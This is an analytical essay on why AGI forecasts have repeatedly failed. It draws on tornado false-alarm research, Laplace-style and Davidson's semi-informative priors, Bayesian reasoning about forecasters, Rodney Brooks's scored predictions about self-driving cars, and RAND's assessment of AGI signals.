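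If a forecast of 2026 worries people barely more than a forecast of 2060, they may not be much reassured when the 2026 forecast fails. *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, published by Neuroscience News, describes a larger experiment that suggests a reason. More than 10,000 participants read different accounts of AI's dangers. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but people remained more worried about job loss, bias and disinformation, which are already happening or seem close.

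Neither experiment tested the effect of missed predictions. A direct test would show one group a record of earlier missed dates, such as Simon's claim about 1980, show another group nothing, and then give both the same new forecast from the same person. If the first group believed the forecast less, the difference would measure the effect of the missed dates. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published, so the claim that failed AGI predictions have reduced the public's trust in researchers is plausible but unproven.

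### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's response to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Researchers have studied it closely in weather forecasting. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning no tornado appears where and when forecasters predicted. This share varies by place, so researchers can check whether people suffer more harm in areas with more false alarms.

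*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. Holding other factors constant, an increase of one standard deviation in an area's ratio, roughly a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The national ratio fell over the years studied, which Simmons and Sutter estimated prevented 4% to 11% of deaths. The obvious explanation is that people stop sheltering after they have sheltered for nothing several times, though casualty records do not show what the victims were thinking.

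*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys about tornado warnings, covering 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Residents overestimated how accurate the warnings were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real ratio in their county. Neither the real ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter, perhaps because those who pay most attention to warnings also notice more of the mistakes.

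These results are hard to reconcile. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which matter more than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms could differ from others in ways their statistics missed. Lim and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and people may exaggerate how carefully they respond. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, called the research on warning accuracy and public response "incomplete and inconclusive". A later briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023), covering several kinds of hazard, favored the view that the effect is real and builds up over time, and added that agencies can limit the damage by being open about their errors.

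Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington studied people's decisions about winter storms and icy roads. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reported that people trusted warnings more, and were more willing to follow them, when the warnings included a probability. A person who hears "a 30% chance of ice" and then sees a dry road has less reason to feel misled than someone who was told that ice was coming.

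A cry-wolf effect is harder to predict for AGI forecasts than for tornado warnings. A tornado warning covers a small area and proves right or wrong within hours. At a false-alarm rate of 75%, a resident who receives four warnings has about a 32% chance that all four are false alarms (0.75⁴, if the warnings are independent), so frustrating experiences accumulate quickly. An AGI forecast may take decades to fail, and by then most of the people who heard it have forgotten it. Its target may also be so vague that nobody agrees whether it failed. If the residents Lim and colleagues surveyed did not know how often their local warnings were wrong, the public is unlikely to know the record of AGI forecasts.

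Tornado warnings also come from one agency, which asks people only to take shelter, perhaps for an hour. AGI forecasts come from professors, company heads, campaigners and journalists, who mostly ask nothing of the listener. A person who remembers that Altman suggested AGI might come in 2025 may trust him less but think no differently of university researchers, whom the Future of Life Institute's respondents already trusted more than the companies. The burden of acting on an AGI forecast falls mainly on governments, whose officials have better records than the public and more reason to look at them. The Lighthill report is the clearest case of a cry-wolf effect in AI, and it concerned a funding body.

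### How the press reports the record

Few people follow AGI forecasts, so most of what the public knows about the misses comes from journalists. One common story is that AGI is always a few years off. Axios ran a version in February 2025, arguing that technology leaders were repeating the promises they had made when ChatGPT appeared. But the article cited no dated prediction that had failed. All its quotations about AGI were recent, and any deadlines in them had yet to pass. As evidence of uneven progress, Axios noted that AI systems still miscounted letters in long words, and that Google had prepared a Super Bowl advertisement in which its AI gave a wrong figure for global Gouda consumption. These were fair criticisms of the products of the time, but they could not show that AGI would be late.

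Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the claims of company heads with the more cautious view of surveyed experts. It included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That prediction was much firmer than his "as soon as" statements, and it has failed. The article also quoted Dario Amodei as saying in Davos that "by 2026 or 2027" AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. In his *Wall Street Journal* interview there, which Axios quoted, he was only "relatively confident" and expected models to get better than people "gradually". Readers who see only one of these quotations will judge his certainty differently depending on which one it is.

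Old quotations lose even more of their context. Lists of failed forecasts usually include Simon's twenty-year prediction but seldom what he wrote about comparative advantage, and many writers find the quotation in *Life* too striking to leave out, although Minsky disputed it. Such lists also omit the many early researchers who gave no date. If ten researchers out of a hundred made predictions that failed, a list of those ten would look the same whether the other ninety had predicted correctly or made no prediction.

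These lists also usually omit forecasts that were too slow. A journalist could fill a similar article with the experts and superforecasters who underestimated AI at programming and at the mathematics olympiad. Those mistakes are harder to make entertaining because they offer nothing like the robot butler that never came. A reader who knows only the famous failures could easily conclude that forecasts about AI are always too optimistic.

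## What seventy years without AGI implies about the next ten

By 2026 AI had been a research field for seventy years. If AGI has still not arrived, those who earlier expected it within a decade were wrong, and people may be tempted to dismiss anyone who expects the same now.

A careful sceptic can make a good case that these failures should lower trust in current forecasts. The founders were sincere and knew the field best, but their predictions failed. Later experts did no better. Shane Legg predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, a period that has almost run out. Mitchell, who quotes him, thinks such predictions fail for reasons that still apply. One is that people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it feels to them. Computers mastered chess long before robots could cope with crowded pavements, though people find chess much harder. If forecasters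 make the same mistake when a model wins a mathematics medal, their dates deserve no more trust than Simon's.

Forecasters also tend to replace a failed date with a later one. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an online essay, asks when this stops being a reasonable adjustment and becomes "making the same mistake over and over". The essay gives no rule for telling the two apart, but recommends that forecasters rethink the question from the beginning after repeated delays.

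The argument mixes two separate kinds of evidence, the seventy years of work without AGI and the poor record of the people who predicted when it would arrive. The seventy years would be some evidence even if nobody had ever predicted a date.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the chance is the same every day, and that before the first sunrise every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The answer is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), as if we had seen one extra day with a sunrise and one without.

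We can treat each year of AGI research since 1956 as a failed trial. After *n* failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year. Seventy failures reduce the annual chance from 50% to 1/72, or 1.4%, and leave a 12.3% chance over the next ten years. That ten-year chance is far from negligible, even though the fall in the annual chance looks like powerful evidence against AGI.

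The problem with the rule is that it starts at 50%. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the rule implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Even Simon was not that optimistic about general intelligence. Most of the fall from 50% to 1.4% therefore corrects an absurd starting point.

The rule's answer also depends on how long each trial lasts. With one-month trials, the chance of AGI in those first ten years becomes 99%, and with two-year trials it becomes 83%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) removed this problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. In their version, something that has not happened in *T* years has a *t*/(*T* + *t*) chance of happening in the next *t* years. After seventy years without AGI, this formula gives a chance of 10/80, or 12.5%, for the next ten. Sevilla and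 Erdil warn that this is still too high where there was good reason to expect a long wait.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering a particular piece of evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they use general knowledge about how long difficult technologies take to develop, but not knowledge of how AI works. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

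He replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-year chance of 1/*F*, where a larger *F* means that AGI looked harder at the outset. In the simplest version of his model, the chance in the next year after *n* failed years is 1/(*n* + *F*). The chance of another failure is then (*n* + *F* − 1)/(*n* + *F*), and for the year after that it is (*n* + *F*)/(*n* + *F* + 1). Multiplying these fractions over *m* years gives (*n* + *F* − 1)/(*n* + *m* + *F* − 1), because the intermediate terms cancel. The chance of AGI within *m* years is one minus that, or *m*/(*n* + *m* + *F* − 1).

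| *F* | Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Annual chance after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 50% | 91% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 21 | 4.8% | 33% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 3.2% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Someone who chose *F* = 21 in 1956 gave AGI an even chance of arriving within twenty years. Seventy years of failure should reduce that person's ten-year forecast from 33% to 10%. With *F* = 300, Davidson's central choice, the forecast barely changes, because that choice implied only a 19% chance of AGI by now. The failures therefore substantially lower the forecasts only of people who expected quick success. A very low forecast today must rest mainly on a belief that AGI was extremely hard from the start, which is why Davidson concluded that the failure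 so far is not strong evidence for a low probability.

Under the formula, the probability of AGI approaches 100% over time, which leaves no chance that AGI will never come. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses the same oddity in Laplace's rule. Davidson dealt with it by reserving some probability, 10% in his central estimate, for AGI being impossible. The sceptic's argument is strongest when we allow for this possibility. Under Laplace's rule, seventy failures in a row have only a 1 in 71 chance if AGI is possible, but they are certain if it is impossible. They would therefore raise the probability that AGI is impossible from 10% to 89%. With *F* = 300, they raise it only to 12%.

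The result depends heavily on *F*, which Davidson chose by rough comparison. He gave most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field had openly tried to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, so seventy years without AGI looks unremarkable, but the list contained only successes. He allowed for this by assuming a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to *F* = 300. He also estimated a first-year chance below 1 in 130 from inventions that transformed work and society, and about 1 in 170 from famous mathematical conjectures, though he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

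As a check, Davidson considered applying the method to every ambitious technology. If the first-year chance were much above 1 in 100, the method would predict more breakthroughs than anyone should expect. A reader of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, his online summary, argued similarly that the prior should also work for mind reading and for defeating ageing. Davidson called all his comparisons fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

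A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial with a sensible probability of success. Davidson had partly answered this objection by also trying models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that AGI is almost impossible in the early years. After about fifty years, these models gave annual probabilities of AGI within a factor of two of the simple model's.

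### Counting work instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so counting each year as one equal trial is odd. Davidson instead counted each 1% increase in the total AI research ever done as a trial. The number of American researchers in all fields had grown by about 4.3% a year, while the number of AI papers had grown by about 11%. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.6 times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

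The seventy years then count as about 180 ordinary years of failure, and the next ten count as 26. With *F* = 300, the ten-year chance becomes 26/(180 + 26 + 299), or about 5%, roughly double the earlier 2.6%. It rises because past failures and future attempts have grown by the same factor while *F* has stayed the same. When most of the doubt comes from *F*, extra future attempts raise the result more than extra past failures lower it. Under Laplace's rule, nearly all the doubt comes from the failures, so the chance stays at about 12%.

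Counting computation raises the result further. Davidson's most aggressive assumption was that by 2036 a dollar would buy a hundred times as much computation as in 2020 and somebody would spend $100 billion on training a single system. The computation used for the largest system would then double 21 times in 16 years, after doubling about 59 times in the previous 64. Counting computation also makes a later starting date more reasonable, because the failures of the 1960s are weak evidence about the 2030s if nobody could have built AGI before computers approached the power of the brain.

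Tom Davidson's central estimates for the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he measured past efforts to build it by years, 8% by research and 15% by computation. His combined estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

Davidson described these as reasonable beliefs for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual reports on how much work people had done and whether AGI existed. That person would never have heard of Deep Blue or ChatGPT. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out evidence about AI's actual abilities made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved so much since then that leaving it out may now make those figures too low.

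In June 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave a 50% chance that by 2034 AI would be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A person who starts at 5% needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not to reach 50%. People who disagree about AGI today mostly disagree about whether recent progress is evidence that strong, and the number of years since 1956 cannot settle that question.

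Even the simplest forecast from history depends on which process we count. For anyone truly ignorant about a process, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's Law, which is to expect the process to last about as long again as it already has. By that rule, the wait for AGI will last another seventy years. But METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, have been growing since 2019, and by the same rule they will grow for another seven years. If they double every seven months, AI will then complete tasks about 4,000 times as long as it can now. Both forecasts can be right only if AGI requires something that very long time horizons do not provide.

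### What a failed prophet's claim is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a prediction should change your mind. Suppose you give AGI a 10% chance of being near, and then the head of an AI company says it is coming soon. Assume such people say "soon" 90% of the time when AGI is near and 60% of the time when it is not.

In 1,000 such situations, AGI would be near in 100, and the company head would say "soon" in 90 of those. AGI would not be near in the other 900, and the company head would say "soon" in 540 of those. You would hear "soon" in 630 cases, and AGI would be near in 90 of them, so your estimate should rise from 10% to 14.3%. If the company head always said "soon", you would hear it in all 1,000 cases, and your estimate should stay at 10%.

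Missed predictions help us estimate the 60%, which is how often people say "soon" when AGI is far away. This rate seems to be high among people who publish dates, judging by the record. Missed predictions don't help us estimate the 90%, which is how often people say "soon" when AGI is near, because nobody has yet observed how people talk in that situation. The closer the two rates are, the weaker the evidence a prediction of "soon" provides that AGI is near, and if they are equal it provides none.

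However, an uninformative prediction does not make AGI less likely, any more than a smoke alarm that sounds all day makes a fire less likely. The predictions would push the estimate below 10% only if people said "soon" more often when AGI was far off than when it was near. That could happen if, for example, companies made their biggest promises when they had the least to show investors, but a sceptic would need evidence that it does.

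Failed predictions are therefore a reason to discount what the forecasters who made them say, but not to lower the prior. The years without AGI do lower it, but Davidson's formula already accounts for them. Lowering it again because people made predictions during those years would count the same failures twice.

There is one exception, where a failed prediction counts against a theory as well as against the person who held it. Anyone who believed that a brain-scale computer for $1,000 was enough for AGI should have changed their mind when such computers arrived without it.

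A second company head with the same habits would raise the estimate from 14.3% to 20% by reaching the same view independently, but would leave it unchanged by only repeating the first. This difference matters for the recorded predictions because many of them came from one circle of futurists.

### Coffee, chain reactions and the choice of comparison

A looser version of the argument compares AI with unrelated false alarms. Scott Alexander's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) answers a claim that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and AI will therefore be safe too. Alexander replied that other worries had been justified. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned many people. To use coffee as a guide, he argued, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common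 than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had.

He also asked why one example should persuade anybody. Someone looking for a scare that came to nothing will find one whether 10% or 90% of all scares came to nothing, so the example should barely change a listener's opinion. For the same reason, a prediction of "soon" is worthless from someone who always says it.

Alexander then applied the test to an argument he had liked. Stuart Russell, who warns about the dangers of AI, often mentions that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander realised that this argument has the same flaw. Rutherford's mistake does not show that superintelligent AI is possible, and is evidence only against complete certainty that such AI is impossible.

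His reply answers the coffee example, but it works less well against a record of AGI predictions. Those predictions all concern roughly the same event, and the collection Armstrong and Sotala studied was not a list of failures picked to make a point. A sceptic can reasonably say that earlier AGI predictions are the right reference class, the group of past cases from which to judge a new one. Mitchell's history of AI springs and winters supports this choice. She adds more recent cases, such as Elon Musk's 2019 promise that over a million fully self-driving cars would be on the road within a year.

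The weakness of this reference class is that it cannot contain a success until AGI arrives, so its failure rate will be 100% whether AGI is a year away or a century away. In 1996 someone could have pointed out that forecasts of a computer chess champion had been failing for almost thirty years, and Deep Blue beat the world champion the following May. A different reference class, forecasts of AI test scores that have been checked against results, has underestimated progress more often than overestimated it since 2021. Someone who used only those forecasts would move every current AGI date earlier.

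There is no neutral rule for choosing the right reference class. Davidson uses several and weights each by how closely it resembles AGI, which is more honest than choosing the one that gives the preferred answer. Missed AGI dates should count against a new forecast mainly when it rests on the same mistake, such as treating success at one narrow task as a measure of general ability.

### Low probabilities that do not rest on past failures

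Sceptics can make their case without citing the failed predictions. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* mentions them as one reason among several. The others include experts' doubts about language models and the discoveries that its author thinks are still needed.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They did not use the seventy years without AGI in their estimate. Their target was AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to require wide deployment. The paper was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

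| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
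| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

Multiplied together, the ten probabilities come to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. Even if every step had an 80% chance, the total would be only 11%. The method is sound if each estimate assumes success at all the earlier steps, but that is hard to do. For instance, if brilliant, fast-learning AI already existed, engineers would have a great deal of help with robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had allowed for this.

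The lowest figure, 16% for the cost step, depends on how much computation the brain performs. They put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, while Davidson used 10¹⁵. If the cost step had an 80% chance instead, the total would be 2%. That is still far below the judges' range, partly because the target includes physical work and a worldwide expansion of industry. An AI that could do all office work in 2043 but had no robots would not meet that target, so the result is a poor guide to how likely AGI is under narrower definitions. Sanders was working at OpenAI when he wrote the paper, so its low estimate did not come from an outsider's dislike of the field.

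In December 2025, Dettmers (2025) argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who expect AGI overlook the physical limits of computers. A reader objected that he had considered only today's graphics processors and ignored analogue chips, which might be far more efficient. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that models could not yet learn reliably from experience. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. He noted that companies were still training models in particular office skills, such as making slides, which would be unnecessary if they expected the models to learn such skills on the job. If a model begins to learn unfamiliar jobs that way, Patel's objection will no longer hold, regardless of how many earlier predictions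 of AGI were wrong.

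## What forecasters now do differently

People have changed how they forecast AI in several ways, most of them in response to mistakes of earlier decades. One change is to settle in advance how a prediction will be judged. Anyone posting Simon's 1957 prediction about computer music on the forecasting website Metaculus today would first have to specify which critics would judge the music and when.

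### Questions with a definite answer

Suppose that in January 2025 Dana and Erik each estimated the chance that a company would be carrying passengers in driverless cars in at least five American cities by the end of the year. Dana said 70% and Erik said 30%. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recorded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that by December Waymo was doing so in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

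The answer was yes, which counts as 1. Dana's Brier score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and Erik's is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. Lower is better, so Dana wins. But Waymo's cars sometimes get advice from people in a control room. If the question had required cars that never need such help, the answer would have been no, and Erik would have won with the same forecast.

| Forecast | Remote help allowed (yes) | No human help allowed (no) |
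|---|---|---|
| Dana: 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Erik: 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If Dana and Erik had not settled this point beforehand, each could now claim to have won. Even with a clear question, one result is little evidence that Dana is the better forecaster, so forecasters now ask many questions about the next year or two. The outcomes of some of these questions showed that LEAP's experts had been too cautious about mathematics.

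A target worded precisely enough for a judge to check is usually narrower and easier to reach than AGI. The median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. They think this probably makes the dates on such sites earlier than those in expert surveys.

### Ranges, conditions and revisions

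According to Muehlhauser, Michie's 1972 survey apparently did not ask computer scientists how confident they were in their answers. Someone who answered "fifty years" may have been almost certain or merely guessing. AI Impacts now asks each researcher for three points on a curve of probability over time, which show how likely they consider early and late dates.

Many public statements are still vaguer than that. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and that the distribution had a long tail. He was right to warn that it could take much longer, but he didn't say how likely that was. A 20% chance of waiting until after 2050 and a 60% chance would both fit his description, so nobody can score the statement.

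Forecasters are also more likely to say what their dates depend on. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical progress will continue, and they list events that could bring another AI winter, including a credit squeeze, a shortage of computing power and a public backlash. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2035 if investment continues and 10% if it collapses, and puts the chance of a collapse at 25%. The overall forecast is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or 32.5%. Quoting only the 40% leaves out the possibility of a collapse.

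Forecasters can excuse a failed prediction by adding a condition after its date has passed. Brooks did not do this with space tourism. In 2018 he predicted that by 2026 companies would be flying customers to the edge of space more than once a week. In January 2026 Blue Origin, one of only two companies in the business, paused its tourist flights for two years to work on landing astronauts on the Moon. Brooks still marked himself as too optimistic in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because he had attached no condition to his prediction. He observed that outside events usually delay new technology.

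Forecasters who change their minds can publish the old date, the new date and the reason, as AI 2027 has done. Readers can then tell whether the forecasters were surprised by AI or found a mistake in their model. Sarma and colleagues consider such revisions a healthy sign, even when the dates move later.

### Radiologists and the difference between ability and use

Forecasters now try to separate what a machine can do from what people will use it for. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, conflated the two at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

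Hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 of them, up 55% from 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

Even the claim about images is hard to score. Within the five years, programs matched specialists on some narrow tests, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms, but no program could do all of a radiologist's image reading. Hinton's advice about training also assumed that hospitals would buy the software and trust it, that regulators would let it work without a doctor, and that demand for scans would stay about the same.

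Better software need not reduce the number of radiologists. Suppose they spend 40% of their time reading scans and the rest choosing scans, carrying out procedures and talking to patients and other doctors. Software that halves the reading time saves 20% of their working day. If each scan still brings the same amount of other work, the same staff can handle 25% more scans. They would all stay busy if demand rose by 25%, and faster results could help cause that rise.

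Software that does well on tests may not save any time. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work with the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR has since measured a modest gain with newer tools, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

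### The promise of driverless cars

Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that company executives made, mostly around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of them had come true, even late.

His count depends on a strict definition. In 2017 a self-driving car meant one that would take its owner anywhere they wanted without human control. The companies now offer taxis that work in certain areas, with people on call to help. When a power cut put out many traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers for jobs such as closing doors that passengers leave open.

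A Waymo spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the car's own system is always in control (*A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars, AI chatbots*). He said that in a confusing situation, staff choose among several possible paths but cannot drive the car remotely.

Passengers mainly care that the car needs no driver, and Waymo provides that. But the executives also expected driverless taxis to be cheap because nobody would have to pay a driver. The companies keep most of that saving if one remote worker can look after fifty cars, but lose much of it if one can look after only two. They do not publish how often their cars need remote help.

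Waymo's service has kept growing, with setbacks. An August 2025 estimate put its fleet at about 1,800 cars in five cities, and the company planned to reach ten cities in 2026. In May 2026 it cut back driving on freeways after several safety incidents. Its competitors are well behind. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, about a year after suspending the service because a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Amazon's Zoox serves small areas of two cities, and at the start of 2026 Tesla's taxis for paying customers still had an employee on board. Driverless taxis arrived years later than the executives predicted in 2017, but people who concluded they would never arrive were also wrong.

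In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks blames bad predictions on confusing the speeds of research, hype, large-scale use and economic change. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. He estimates that software usually takes twenty years or more to spread, that hardware takes longer, and that a technology must be in wide use for over fifty years to reshape an economy.

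A reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, and Brooks replied that this was the mistake of believing that "this time is different". His examples support caution, but answering the question would require figures on how fast recent technologies have spread. SpaceX's growth, which surprised Brooks, suggests that the periods may be getting shorter. Its total number of Falcon 9 launches rose from 46 in 2018 to 582 eight years later, or about 38% a year.

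### A sceptic's public record

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of iRobot, published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every year until 2050. He leaves the original wording and dates unchanged and adds his comments beside them.

Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. This commits him to more than the company heads' similar-sounding "as early as 2026", because "no earlier than 2032" is wrong if the event happens in 2031. The weakness of his form is that he is also correct if the event comes in 2090 or never. He deals with this by saying when he was too optimistic, even where the prediction was technically right.

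| Prediction made in 2018 | What happened | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right, but far too optimistic |
| A conversational agent with long-term context is in use by 2025 | Chatbots talk fluently, but he thinks they still lack a proper memory | Too optimistic |
| AI's next big thing after deep learning emerges between 2023 and 2027, from work already published | Large language models took that place in 2023 | Right, but he had no idea it would be language models |
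| A driverless taxi picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major US city, no earlier than 2032 | Waymo's service in San Francisco looked like this by the start of 2025 | In dispute, because people help the cars |

Brooks was too generous in judging his own prediction about driverless taxis. He fairly points out that Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops, but a neutral judge might well have marked the prediction wrong. He was stricter about his prediction that such services would not reach fifty of the hundred biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts taxis with remote helpers, which makes it easier to prove him wrong, and still expects to be right because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty during 2027. In July 2026 he marked that prediction and six others before their dates had arrived. He is probably right about them, but he could have waited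 without losing anything.

He also left out a prediction he nearly made, that the price of Bitcoin would fall from about $13,000 to $200, because he decided he had no expertise in the subject. That was good practice whatever the price did later, and it improved his record, as Bitcoin has never come close to $200 since.

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. In the same years, forecasters of mathematics and coding scores were too pessimistic. Most of Brooks's predictions concern machines that have to work in streets, homes or space, where progress has been much slower than on tests. His record is therefore good evidence about robots but weaker evidence about AI that works only on a computer. Because he gives no probabilities, nobody can calculate his Brier score or check his calibration.

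### Which signals RAND trusts

Sarma and colleagues rated the signals that people commonly use to judge how close AGI is. They rated each signal for consistency and independence, and they warn that a high rating does not mean the signal predicts the date accurately.

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Computing power alone is not enough |
| Investment | High | Investors can be wrong |
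| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions differ and participants may be biased |
| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium | The pattern may break if methods or tests change |
| Predictions of a specific year | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree about how fast AI will spread |

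The rating for computing power is easy to accept. The computing used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and researchers can measure this growth without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Investment is weaker evidence than its rating suggests. Sarma and colleagues themselves observe that the companies spending the most are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm those predictions. A company may also spend heavily because it fears falling behind a competitor, even if it doubts that AGI is close.

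Forecasters have moved their dates earlier, but that does not show which way they will move them next. Someone who gives 2045 today and fully expects to say 2040 next year already has a reason to say 2040. If forecasters have taken account of everything they know, their next revision should be as likely to move the date later as earlier.

### Forecasts that change what happens

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling regularly. Chip makers came to treat this pattern, known as Moore's law, as a schedule. Their American trade association used it as the baseline for its plans, and each company knew it would fall behind if it missed the next doubling. Moore said the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

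Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts can work as Moore's law did, and that distant dates may discourage investment just as near ones attract it. But the founders' optimism helped attract funding in the 1960s without producing the machines they had predicted. Moore's law worked as a plan because the industry could measure its progress and usually had some idea of how to make the next chip.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If somebody forecasts a dangerous AGI by 2030 and governments respond by slowing its development, the forecast will score badly although it was useful. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to ask how the date would change under different policies or levels of investment. Officials could also use the answers to judge whether their actions would make a difference, which they cannot do with a single probability.

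People with money at stake may try to influence forecasts. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Few people want to tie up money for decades in a contract on AGI, so a wealthy investor in an AI company could move the price with fairly small purchases and make AGI look closer than other traders believe.

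### Problems that better practice has not solved

Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do as well on AGI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI after months of discussion. Averaging the two groups' forecasts gives a single number but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found no evidence about whether superforecasters' skill at forecasting or AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more for predicting AGI.

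The tests behind many short questions also become less useful as models improve. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, compared with around 90% for human experts. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, and the test was hardly any use for comparing them. A forecaster who had become skilled at predicting MMLU scores had to start again with another test.

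High scores on AI tests can be misleading. When researchers hid one of the possible answers to MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions during training. In 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public ranking of chatbots but released a substantially different one. Keeping test questions secret and replacing them every month would help with the first problem, and having an outside organisation test the released model can deal with the second.

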